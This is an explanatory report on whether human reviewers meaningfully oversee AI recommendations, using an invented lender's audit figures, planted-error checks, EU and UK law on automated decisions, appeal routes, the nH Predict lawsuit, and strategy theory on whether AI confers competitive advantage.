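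The self-reliance score comes from only 60 cases, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.37. Each officer would have about six such cases, far too few to compare officers. The small number matters because people respond differently to AI help. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a study of medical image reading by Yu and colleagues in which AI help made some readers better and others worse, unpredictably.

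The lender's officers may also catch fewer errors in ordinary work than they did in the audit, because they ordinarily see the AI's recommendation at the start. People who think about a case before seeing the AI's answer seem less prone to *anchoring*, the pull of a first figure or suggestion on later judgement.

### Why the override rate proves nothing alone

Teams with the same override rate can get very different results. The table shows three teams that handle the same 1,000 applications with the same AI, each with an override rate of 4.5%.

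| Team | Overrides | Correct | Wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only when the AI is wrong | 45 | 45 | 0 | 94.5% |
| The lender's officers | 45 | 15 | 30 | 88.5% |
| Overrides only when the AI is right | 45 | 0 | 45 | 85.5% |

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers had followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers judge cases independently.

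A target for overrides would make decisions worse. Suppose the lender's managers thought its 4.5% override rate was too low and asked for 8%. If officers met the target by overriding 35 more recommendations at random, about 32 of those overrides would be wrong, and accuracy would fall from 88.5% to about 85.6%. Hiring offers some evidence that overrides can do harm. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, cite research by Hoffman and colleagues that linked managers' overrides of test-based recommendations to shorter employee tenure.

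The rate is still useful as an alarm. If it fell from 4.5% to 1% in the month after a staffing cut, the decision owner should find out why.

### Planted errors and time per case

A full audit is too slow to repeat every month, but the lender can plant errors in ordinary work. X-ray screening software already does something similar. It inserts a fictional threat into an image at unpredictable intervals and tells the screener at once whether she caught it. According to the EDPS, this keeps operators attentive and records how they perform.

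The lender could take past applications for which the panel has agreed an answer, change the identifying details and attach the wrong recommendation. Adding four a week would increase the officers' work by about 1%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, about 38 of the 385 applications that arrive each week already carry a wrong recommendation, so four more would hardly change what officers expect to see. After a year the lender would have about 200 results. If officers caught the error in 30 of them, their true catch rate would probably lie between 11% and 21%.

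The planted files should contain different kinds of error, such as a missing event, a misread figure or another trader's accounts, so that the lender can see which kinds get through. Officers should know that some files are planted, but not which ones, and should learn the right answer soon after reviewing each one. The lender can only plant errors it has thought of, so the test doesn't show whether officers would catch other kinds. The lender also has to stop the software from sending letters or recording loans for traders who don't exist.

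Time per case is easier to collect because the software can log it. A short time can show that control was impossible. If half the steady files close within five minutes, officers cannot have read three years of accounts in those files, whatever the override rate. Long times are much weaker evidence of control, since an officer may leave a file open while she takes a phone call. The lender can learn more by comparing the time officers spend on files with planted errors to the time they spend on other files. If the times are equal, officers probably did not notice anything odd.

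Time pressure is a well-known cause of weak review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that having a person approve every decision gives the strongest human control but turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for reviewing automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but management prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy, and many staff processed them without a proper check.

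The invented lender would face the same pressure after a suspension of its AI tool. Officers clearing the backlog at only 30 minutes per file would have the least time to spot errors in the weeks when they are getting used to the tool again, so the lender should plant extra errors during that period.

### What experiments have found

Experiments have often produced the same pattern as the lender's audit. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported the results as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from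 −0.39 to −0.07).

The average hides large differences. Where the AI was stronger than the people, adding people lowered performance relative to the AI (−0.54). Where people were stronger, the combination beat both (0.46). In one set of experiments with the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time, the results depended on how good people were at the task:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
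|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who outperform the AI are also better at knowing when to trust it. This fits the lender, whose officers perform worse than the AI overall and switch almost as readily when it is wrong as when it is right.

The loss seemed to fade in the newest of those studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction for studies from 2022 and 2023. But the loss reappeared in a much larger set of experiments on *generative AI*, which produces text, images and other content. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53), and again did worse than the better of people alone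 and AI alone (−0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. The second result also rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments had tested the AI alone.

Explaining the AI's recommendations may not give people control over the decision. The 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 analysis linked them to larger gains over people working alone. Neither result shows what happens when the AI is wrong. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, in which wrong recommendations with simple, readable explanations lowered their accuracy. In a study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms, wrong suggestions reduced accuracy at every level of experience. An evaluator should not accept a supplier's explanation feature as evidence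 of control.

The studies that compare people with AI mostly use tasks the researchers designed, and score one outcome such as accuracy. They don't show that organisations should remove the reviewer wherever the AI scores higher. A lender may need a person because the law requires one, or because somebody has to explain a refusal to the trader and take over when the tool fails. It should then state that purpose and test whether the reviewer serves it, instead of assuming that the reviewer's approval also improves accuracy.

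Dividing the work may be more promising than having a person check everything. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though that finding is a correlation. Suppose 200 of the lender's 1,000 audited files had irregular accounts, including 50 of the 60 cases that only the officer got right and 30 of the 150 that only the AI got right. Using the officer's own judgement on irregular files and the AI's recommendation on steady ones would get 920 right, or 92%, more than either achieves alone. Officers would still decide the steady files, but would depart from the recommendation only when they could point to a fact that the tool had missed or misread.

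### Can oversight rules protect bad systems?

Ben Green (2021) argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm because people mostly cannot do what the rules expect of them. A government can then adopt a flawed algorithm, point to the person assigned to check it, and avoid the harder question of whether to use it at all. Such rules also help agencies and suppliers escape accountability, while the reviewer may take the blame for errors she had no real chance to catch.

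The invented lender could truthfully tell a regulator that an officer reviews every refusal, and the regulator might not ask how many mistakes the officers catch. In the audit, they caught 15 out of 100. Research by Sele and Chugunova, cited in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), suggests that having a person in the process makes people more willing to use AI but may lower accuracy.

Green proposes replacing reliance on individual reviewers with *institutional oversight*. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification and evidence through a democratic process before the agency could use the algorithm.

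Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence on human oversight is mixed, but they point to studies in which operators caught errors by automated systems. They warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has defined what makes it effective. In their view, Green's evidence shows that reviewers fail when they lack the necessary conditions, and organisations can provide them. Experiments cannot yet show how often organisations do so in practice.

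Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, criticises oversight rules for a different reason. He says it is a fallacy to require a human because AI is unreliable without also examining the limits of people, and that the test should be whether human involvement leads to a better outcome. Zhang and Green would probably advise the lender differently. Zhang's test gives it a reason to drop the officers' review if the review lowers accuracy. Green's argument gives it a reason to ask whether it should use the model at all, since the 10% of recommendations that are wrong would go unchecked if it dropped the review.

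The EDPS takes a position between Green and the defenders of oversight. It wants organisations to combine human review with public evaluation and approval before deployment, and to reject systems that breach fundamental rights instead of relying on a reviewer to correct them. It also describes Laux's proposal to build distrust of reviewers into the process, for instance by rotating them and publishing their test results. The EDPS warns that this may fail where the organisation's norms are biased, as the study of hiring and lending professionals suggests they can be.

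Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, finds that keeping a person in the process is becoming the default safeguard in US public-sector policy. Green's objection is strongest where nobody has tested the reviewers. An organisation can answer much of it by running the audit before it adopts a system and publishing the result.

### The legal tests

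**Article 14 of the EU AI Act** requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable those people to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
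- stop it safely

Article 26 adds the deployer's duty to appoint competent reviewers, and both duties apply to lending from December 2027.

The list contains no pass mark. Officers who have taken a course on automation bias may be aware of it and still accept 85 wrong recommendations out of 100. Sterz and colleagues also note that the list mixes specific items, such as a stop button, with vague ones, and omits any need to understand the system's input. When an AI reads a trader's accounts, an officer who doesn't know which documents it received cannot tell what it missed. But the Article also requires oversight to be effective, which Sterz and colleagues read as a minimum standard. A lender could use audit results to show a court whether it meets that standard, but a completed checklist would not be enough.

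Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the outcome. Under EU guidelines, human review exempts a decision from Article 22 only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change it and considers all the relevant data.

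The SCHUFA ruling treats a credit score as an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it, but sets no percentage. The invented lender's final decisions match the AI in 95.5% of 1,000 cases, but in 790 of the 1,000 the officer had already reached the same answer independently. In the other 210, the officer first disagreed with the AI, and the final decision followed the AI 165 times, or 79%. This second percentage is a better measure of the AI's influence. A lender with that figure would struggle to argue that its officers were deciding for themselves, even if the ruling did not cover its in-house recommendations.

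The lender should also keep evidence on individual files, because Article 22 protects each applicant individually. An officer may have studied 900 files carefully and signed off the next one in two minutes. If an applicant disputes a refusal, the officer's first judgement, the time she spent and the documents she opened would be better evidence than the audit.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The law allows most such decisions, with stricter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under the ICO's draft guidance, whether human involvement is meaningful depends on the reviewer's training, their power to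 change the outcome and whether they act in time.

If a regulator found that the invented lender's officers were only signing off the AI's answers, the lender would need one of the three legal grounds to continue in the EU, but in the UK it could usually continue if it provided the safeguards. In either place, it could no longer claim that an officer had made the decision. It would have to tell traders that the process was automated and give them a working way to challenge a refusal.

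## Giving affected people a way to contest the decision

Each year, the invented lender refuses 8,000 of its 20,000 applicants. Of those refused, 240 appeal and 120 win. To get a wrong refusal changed, a trader has to know that AI played a part, receive reasons she can dispute, and find a route to appeal. Someone with the power to reverse the decision must then review it afresh while she still needs the money. If she wins, the lender should check whether the same mistake affected other traders. An evaluator can test most of this by following a few refusals from the refusal letter to the final decision.

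### Notice and reasons

A trader who does not know that software read her accounts has no reason to suspect that it misread them. The refusal letter should therefore state what the AI did, for example that it summarised her bank statements and recommended refusal before a loan officer decided. The letter should also list the documents the AI used, so that she can spot what is missing, such as the insurer's letter about the flood.

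Reasons vary in how much they help her. Here are three ways the lender could explain the same refusal:

| Reason in the letter | What the trader can do with it |
|---|---|
| "Your application did not meet our lending criteria." | Guess |
| "We would have approved you if your monthly sales had been 10% higher." | Increase her sales and apply again |
| "Your sales fell by 85% in April and May, and your file contains no explanation." | Send proof of the flood |

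The reasons given to the trader must also cover the officer's part in the decision. If the officer refused because the shop's rent seemed too high, an accurate explanation of only the model's output would lead the trader to dispute the wrong point.

The lender can prevent some appeals by showing each trader the AI's summary of her accounts before an officer decides, and asking her what it has left out. This costs little, and she is the most likely to notice that the flood is missing.

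### Evidence that can reverse a refusal

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes contestability from *recourse*. Recourse means accepting the decision as correct and telling the person what to change about herself to get a different one, as the second letter does. Contestability means recognising that the decision may be wrong and looking for evidence that would overturn it.

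They define a wrong decision by the organisation's own standard. Suppose the lender wants to approve everyone whose chance of repaying is above a threshold τ, say 90%, and p(x) is the true chance that a trader with the facts x will repay. The correct decision on those facts is to approve her if p(x) > τ. But the lender has only a model's estimate, p̂, and the facts as it recorded them, x̃, so it approves her if p̂(x̃) > τ. Her refusal is *epistemically contestable* if the two rules give different answers, and *normatively contestable* if she would have repaid, whatever the probabilities.

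The normative ground for contesting a decision is stronger but harder to establish. Of ten traders who each have a 70% chance of repaying, about seven would repay, but nobody can tell in advance which ones.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should make an organisation reverse a decision if it takes its own standard seriously. For the trader whose shop flooded, they could look like this:

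- **Incorrect feature values.** The tool recorded her insurance payout as a new loan. With the correct entry, her estimated chance of repaying rises from 84% to 93%.
- **Predictive multiplicity.** The supplier could have chosen any of ten equally well-supported models, and four of them would have approved her.
- **Neglected overruling evidence.** She has reopened and holds signed orders for the rest of the year, which the model never considered.

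The usual methods for explaining a model do not supply such evidence. A *counterfactual* explanation gives a change that would have altered the result, like the 10% rise in sales. LIME builds a simple approximation of the model around one case to show which details raised or lowered the score. If LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved the trader's chances, which makes little sense, the model is probably wrong about some cases like hers. But the lender can accept this and still maintain that her own score was on the correct side of the cutoff. Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Anchors, a method that looks for details sufficient to determine the result.

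An odd explanation is still a good reason to investigate, and doing so may reveal an incorrect entry. Predictive multiplicity is harder for the trader to use, because she cannot build ten models herself. It could also make many refusals near the threshold contestable at once. The lender would not have to approve all of these traders, but could have an officer decide their files without the AI, since the model's answer depended on an arbitrary choice.

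None of this helps a trader who thinks the 90% threshold is too strict, because the framework does not cover the organisation's own standards. The lender could consult traders when it sets the threshold, since an appeal about one loan is a poor way to change a rule that applies to 20,000 applications.

### Rights under EU law

The GDPR and the EU AI Act cover different situations and give the affected person different rights.

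| | GDPR | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions with such effects that rely on a listed high-risk system, even if a person decides |
| Notice | The organisation must disclose the automated decision-making | The deployer must tell people that it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them |
| Explanation | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
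| Challenge | Human intervention, a chance to give her view, and a right to contest | A complaint to a regulator, but no right to have the decision changed |

Under the AI Act, a person can ask for an explanation only if she believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Lenders should probably be ready for such requests by December 2027.

If an officer at the invented lender really makes the decision, the AI Act will entitle the trader to an explanation, but neither it nor the GDPR entitles her to contest the refusal. If the officer only signs off the AI's answer, the GDPR entitles her to both. The lender should offer every refused trader the same appeal, which would also avoid arguments about how much the officer did.

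In February 2025, the CJEU, which had decided the SCHUFA case, clarified in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* what explanation the GDPR requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of how the process had actually used their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough. Such a counterfactual explanation could meet the Court's standard without giving the person the kind of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues consider sufficient for a reversal.

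They argue that people in the EU already have some legal rights to that evidence. Incorrect data is the clearest case, because the GDPR lets a person obtain a copy of the data an organisation holds about her and have mistakes corrected. She can also use her right to give her view to raise neglected facts. But no article of the GDPR expressly entitles her to know what equally good models would have decided.

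### The appeal itself

People should be able to appeal without legal knowledge or a new form. A trader could reply to the refusal letter, upload a document or phone the lender, and the lender should accept an appeal from her accountant or an advice charity acting for her. She needs enough time to collect evidence, which might be 60 days if she is waiting for an insurer's report.

An officer who has not seen the file should handle the appeal. As in the lender's audit, she should write down her own decision before she looks at the recommendation or the first officer's reasons. She should base it on the accounts and the trader's new evidence. She must be able to approve the loan without the first officer's consent. If the lender counts reversals against the officer who made the original decision, colleagues may hesitate to overturn one another.

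At 90 minutes each, 240 appeals a year take 360 hours, or 36 hours for each of the 10 officers. Fewer than five appeals arrive in an average week, so the lender could promise an answer within five working days. The GDPR generally allows an organisation one month to respond to a request, and two more for complex cases, but a month is too late for a trader who needs money for next week's stock.

If the trader loses her appeal, the reviewer should answer the points she raised. If the letter only confirms the original decision, she can't tell whether anyone read her evidence.

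The lender's fallback tool could also catch errors before anyone appeals. The lender could run every refusal through both tools and send the file to another officer if the tools disagree. If they disagreed as often as the old and new versions of the first tool did (8%), officers would recheck 640 refusals a year, which would take about 510 hours at 48 minutes a file. The check would miss mistakes that both tools make. For example, if the insurer's letter never reached the file, both would probably recommend refusal.

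### The nH Predict case

A US lawsuit shows how hard it can be to establish who made a decision. *Medicare Advantage* plans are private insurance plans that provide the benefits of *Medicare*, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. In spring 2022 Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old UnitedHealthcare customer in Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter by insurance industry critic Wendell Potter.

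The estates of Lokken and another patient sued in November 2023. *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company used AI "in place of real medical professionals" to deny care. The AI is nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will need to stay in a *skilled nursing facility*, which provides short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay.

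In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth's lawyers describe who decides whether to cover care. About 2,000 *care coordinators*, licensed clinicians such as nurses and physical therapists, deal with patients and facilities. They can approve care but cannot deny it. If they cannot determine whether care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 *medical directors*, who are doctors. The company maintains that only medical directors deny coverage, and that they assess each patient against Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict.

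The same document describes a less direct influence. Coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient should stay, although the company says they set the schedule using their own clinical judgement. A prediction of 20 days could therefore lead a coordinator to review the stay around day 20. The doctor who then ends the stay may never have seen the prediction, but the review might have happened later without it.

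According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents show that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline. Healthcare Finance News attributes the target to an investigation by the news outlet STAT, which the lawsuit cites. For a 20-day prediction, 1% is about five hours, so the target was probably workable only as an average over many patients. Even an average target would give coordinators a reason to refer patients who stayed past the predicted date.

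UnitedHealth has denied from the start that nH Predict decides coverage. In 2023 a spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company bases its decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the customer's plan. In 2026 the company described nH Predict as a care-support tool that helps guide recovery planning, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

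In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in the lawsuit against UnitedHealthcare because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two claims based on the insurance contract to proceed. UnitedHealthcare's documents told customers that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, and the remaining question is whether the company did this. Other organisations could face the same question. If the invented lender's terms state that a loan officer decides every application, a refused trader may one day ask it to prove that.

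**The March 2026 order.** The plaintiffs asked for internal records, and on 9 March Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins granted much of the request. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires the company to hand over, among other things:

- documents discussing or analysing nH Predict, including whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions
- policies and training material on nursing-facility claims back to January 2017, more than two years before UnitedHealthcare's plans began using the tool
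- performance, pay and disciplinary records of care coordinators and medical directors back to November 2017
- records of how UnitedHealth's AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict, and the names of the board's members
- documents on the savings it expected from buying naviHealth
- documents on government investigations into its use of AI in these claims

Elkins refused access to the tool's source code, data and rules, and to the medical guidelines behind it. But she found the records of coordinators' performance measures "directly relevant", rejecting UnitedHealth's argument that they were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny care. She gave more weight to how managers rewarded staff than to the code when considering who really decided.

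Her order also mentions a US Senate investigation, which found that the insurer's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because the insurer began using the contractor and its tool together, readers cannot tell from the increase which of them caused it. Elkins did not rule on whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and left that question for a later stage.

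**Later rulings.** Elkins's *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) gave the company more time to produce the records. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), on 1 September she also allowed the company to add a defence under the *filed-rate doctrine*, which can bar customers from claiming damages over a price that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs want to recover part of their premiums because they believe they paid for a review by professionals and did not get one. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they had objected that the company identified this defence by 14 May but did not ask for permission to add it until 10 August.

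In May, Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for asking the court to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of all affected customers, with the case expected to be ready for trial in about December 2027. In its September ruling, the court asked both sides for proposals to extend the remaining deadlines, so these dates may move. Even on the May timetable, a trial would start more than five years after Lokken's coverage ended. A patient who needs nursing care this month can't wait for a court, so the insurer's own appeal process matters far more to her.

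### What appeals reveal about errors

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has measured how such appeals turn out. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, June 2026) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities that 19 Medicare Advantage companies handled in June 2024. The companies denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their doctors or facilities appealed against 18% of the denials, and the companies overturned 95% of the appealed denials.

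naviHealth processed half of all the requests. It denied 14%, compared with 11% at companies that handled requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. When patients appealed against naviHealth's denials, the insurers overturned 97%. HHS OIG concluded that some patients had initially been refused care they needed, and questioned whether insurers were training and supervising their contractors properly. It recommended that the agency running Medicare find out what was going wrong in the first reviews, and the agency neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation.

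HHS OIG does not attribute the denials to nH Predict. Its figures cover requests for admission, and UnitedHealth's lawyers say that coordinators stopped using the tool for those in May 2023, a year before the period studied. Lokken's case was about ending an existing stay. The 97% figure therefore can't show how accurate nH Predict is, though it does show that naviHealth's denials were rarely upheld when challenged.

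Appeals also reveal little about the denials that nobody challenged. Out of every 100 denials, patients appealed against 18, and the insurers reversed about 17 (18 × 0.95). If every reversal corrected a mistake, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 17%, if all 82 unchallenged denials were right, to 99%, if all 82 were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true share is likely well below 99%. Some reversals may also reflect information that the first reviewer didn't have.

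This problem affects the widely shared claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of the denials patients challenged were reversed but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those numbers, about two in every 1,000 denials were reversed.

The invented lender can do better by checking refusals that nobody appealed against. It draws 200 at random, and its panel of senior officers finds that 24 were wrong.

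- Refusals without an appeal: 8,000 − 240 = 7,760.
- Share wrong in the sample: 24 ÷ 200 = 12%.
- Wrong refusals among those without an appeal: 7,760 × 0.12 = about 930.
- Adding the 120 successful appeals: about 1,050 wrong refusals in all.

| Method | Estimated wrong refusals | Share of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Count successful appeals only | 120 | 1.5% |
| Assume all refusals are wrong as often as those appealed | 4,000 | 50% |
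| Add a random sample of the rest | about 1,050 | 13% |

Only about one in nine wrongly refused traders got the decision changed. Based on the sample, the true number of wrong refusals is probably between about 760 and 1,460. A sample of 800 files would narrow that range to about 890 to 1,240, but at 90 minutes a file, each panel member would need 1,200 hours instead of 300. The smaller sample is enough to show that appeals leave most wrong refusals uncorrected.

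The lender should mix approved files in with the refusals the panel reviews, just as the audit mixed in other files. The panel will still miss some errors, because a refusal looks correct when the file contains no evidence of the flood. To find these, the lender could phone 50 of the 200 traders and ask whether anything in the summary was wrong or missing. If the calls uncover several more wrong refusals, the figure of 1,050 is too low.

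The sample can also show who does not appeal. Suppose traders who need an interpreter make up 20% of wrong refusals in the sample but only 5% of successful appeals. The lender would have good reason to suspect that its letters or appeal route don't work for these traders, but it would need more files to be confident, because the sample contains only 24 wrong refusals.

The lender shouldn't set a target for reducing appeals or reversals, because the easiest way to meet it is to make appealing harder. If clearer letters raised appeals from 240 to 800 and the success rate fell from 50% to 40%, 320 traders would get a wrong refusal corrected instead of 120. The extra 560 appeals would take 840 hours, about half of one officer's working year, and the lender should budget for that before it rewrites the letters.

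### Correcting similar cases

A successful appeal can reveal a fault that affects people who never appealed. Suppose 15 of the lender's 120 successful appeals involve the same fault: the tool records insurance payouts as new loans. If traders with this problem are as likely to win an appeal as other wrongly refused traders, the fault has caused an estimated 130 wrong refusals (15 ÷ 120 × 1,050).

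The lender can find the other affected applicants by checking for insurance payments in applications refused since the tool began misreading them. It can do this only if it has kept, for each application, the documents the tool received, the version of the tool, its recommendation and the lending rules in force at the time. If the supplier holds some of these records, the contract should let the lender search them.

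Officers then decide the affected files again without the AI's recommendation. If they find that a trader was wrongly refused, the lender should write to explain the mistake and offer the loan without waiting for an appeal. Some traders will have borrowed elsewhere or closed their businesses by then, and a late offer won't undo that.

Until the supplier fixes the fault, an officer should check every recommended refusal that involves an insurance payment. When the corrected version arrives, the lender should run it on the same 15 files before it stops the manual checks.

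## Whether the AI gives a competitive advantage

The invented lender pays for its audits and appeals out of what it saved by cutting its loan officers from 19 to 10. Suppose each post costs $96,000 a year:

- Nine fewer posts: 9 × $96,000 = $864,000.
- Licence for the tool, plus audits, appeals and other review: $400,000.
- Net saving: $464,000 a year.

The lender would save less if it made the decision safer. It would save $80,000 with 14 officers, or $314,000 with 10 officers and a second supplier's tool costing, say, $150,000 a year.

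The $464,000 is a gain over the lender's own past results, whereas a competitive advantage is a gain over other lenders. The advantage is durable if it remains after they can buy the same tool. The lender approves 12,000 loans a year, so it saves about $39 on each. If a rival saves the same amount and cuts its fees by $39, the lender must match the cut or lose customers. Traders then get the benefit of the tool, and neither lender has an advantage.

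### Barney's four questions

Jay Barney, a professor of strategic management at the University of Utah, developed a widely used test of whether an advantage will last. An early version, in Barney's *Firm resources and sustained competitive advantage*, had four indicators: value, rareness, imitability and substitutability. Barney (1995), in *Looking inside for Competitive Advantage*, turned the test into questions for managers, treating substitution as a form of imitation and adding a question about organisation:

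- *Value*: does the resource help the company exploit an opportunity or neutralise a threat?
- *Rareness*: how many competitors already have it?
- *Imitability*: would it cost competitors more to obtain than it cost the company?
- *Organisation*: do the company's structure, controls and pay allow it to use the resource fully?

A resource that is valuable but common gives a company only *competitive parity*, meaning it keeps level with rivals. A resource that is both valuable and rare gives at least a temporary advantage. The advantage lasts only if rivals would find the resource costly to imitate.

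Rivals can imitate a resource by building the same thing or finding a substitute. Barney gives the example of Caterpillar, which built a worldwide service network for its construction machines with government support during the Second World War. No competitor could expect the same support, so copying the network would have cost a rival more. Komatsu found a substitute by making machines that broke down less often and needed less servicing.

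Here is the test applied to the invented lender:

| Resource | Valuable? | Rare? | Hard to imitate? | Does the lender use it well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's model | Yes, it saves $464,000 a year | No, any lender can buy it | No | Yes |
| Repayment records | Only if they improve decisions | The records are, but their patterns may not be | Depends on who else can learn from them | Not yet |
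| Officers' judgement | Yes, in 60 of 1,000 audited cases only the officer was right | Partly | Yes, it takes years to build | No, officers gave up 45 of those 60 right answers |
| Workflow | Yes, treating irregular files separately could raise accuracy from 88.5% to 92% | For now | The rule is easy to copy, but officers' habits are harder | Partly |
| Customer relations | Yes, traders return and accountants refer clients | Yes | Yes, they took years to build | At risk if officers have less time for traders |

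The model gives the lender competitive parity at best. The lender's customer relations are the resource most likely to give it a durable advantage, although a rival might find a substitute, as Komatsu did. A trader who can get an answer online within an hour may not care which lender her accountant recommends. The lender may also have damaged these relations when it cut its officers. It can check by comparing the share of traders who came back for another loan before and after the cut.

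### Can AI that everyone can buy give an edge?

In a 2024 article introduced on the BCG Henderson Institute website, Jay Barney and Martin Reeves argue that AI cannot give a company a competitive advantage for long. Steam engines, electric motors and personal computers transformed whole industries, but few companies gained a lasting advantage from them because almost every competitor had to adopt them. Barney and Reeves expect generative AI to follow the same course, with early adopters profiting until the rest catch up. They think it is more likely to remove an existing advantage than to create one. However, if a company already has an advantage that rivals cannot replicate with AI, it may be able to use AI to increase the benefit from that advantage.

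Barney made a similar case with David Wingate and Barclay Burns in 2025. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, a summary of their article, concludes that companies wanting an edge in innovation should cultivate their employees' creativity. In the University of Utah's *Don't look to AI for a competitive advantage*, Barney imagines several people asking a chatbot for seven new toothbrush ideas and all getting the same list, though he reports no test of this. In *The Role of AI in Sustainable Business Growth*, an episode of the Eccles Business Buzz podcast, he said that companies cut costs with AI by taking people out of the process. The invented lender saved money this way, and any lender with the same software could do so too.

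Kemp (2024), in *Competitive Advantage Through Artificial Intelligence*, starts from a similar view of the technology. By default, AI has three weaknesses as a source of advantage:

- It is *generic*. Two companies that apply the same method to the same data get the same result.
- It is *explicit*. A company has to store its data and methods on a machine, where hackers or departing employees can copy them.
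- It is *myopic*. A budget airline's AI might correctly work out that a customer would pay $2,000 for a short flight, without recognising that charging it would ruin the airline's low-cost reputation.

But Kemp argues that a company can overcome these weaknesses by fitting AI to its circumstances, which she calls *situating* it. *Grounding* means choosing what the AI learns from, and sometimes producing new data for it. Booking.com, for example, offers customers experimental deals to learn their preferences. *Bounding* means limiting what competitors' AI can learn, for instance through encryption and confidentiality agreements. *Recasting* means changing the software and the work around it until they suit each other and the company's strategy.

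In her theory, even unique data gives a company no advantage if it shows the same patterns as a rival's data, because the two AIs will then behave alike. She expects a company to do better when its own staff label the training examples, since the labels reflect judgement that outsiders can't easily reproduce. At the invented lender, the panel's answers on disputed files would be labels of this kind.

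Kemp built the theory from earlier research and did not test it on companies. Moser, Glaser and Lindebaum (2024) object in a published reply, *Taking Situatedness Seriously in Theorizing About Competitive Advantage Through Artificial Intelligence*, that pursuing AI could just as well harm a company's competitive advantage. The lender would be an example if its staff cuts drove away returning traders.

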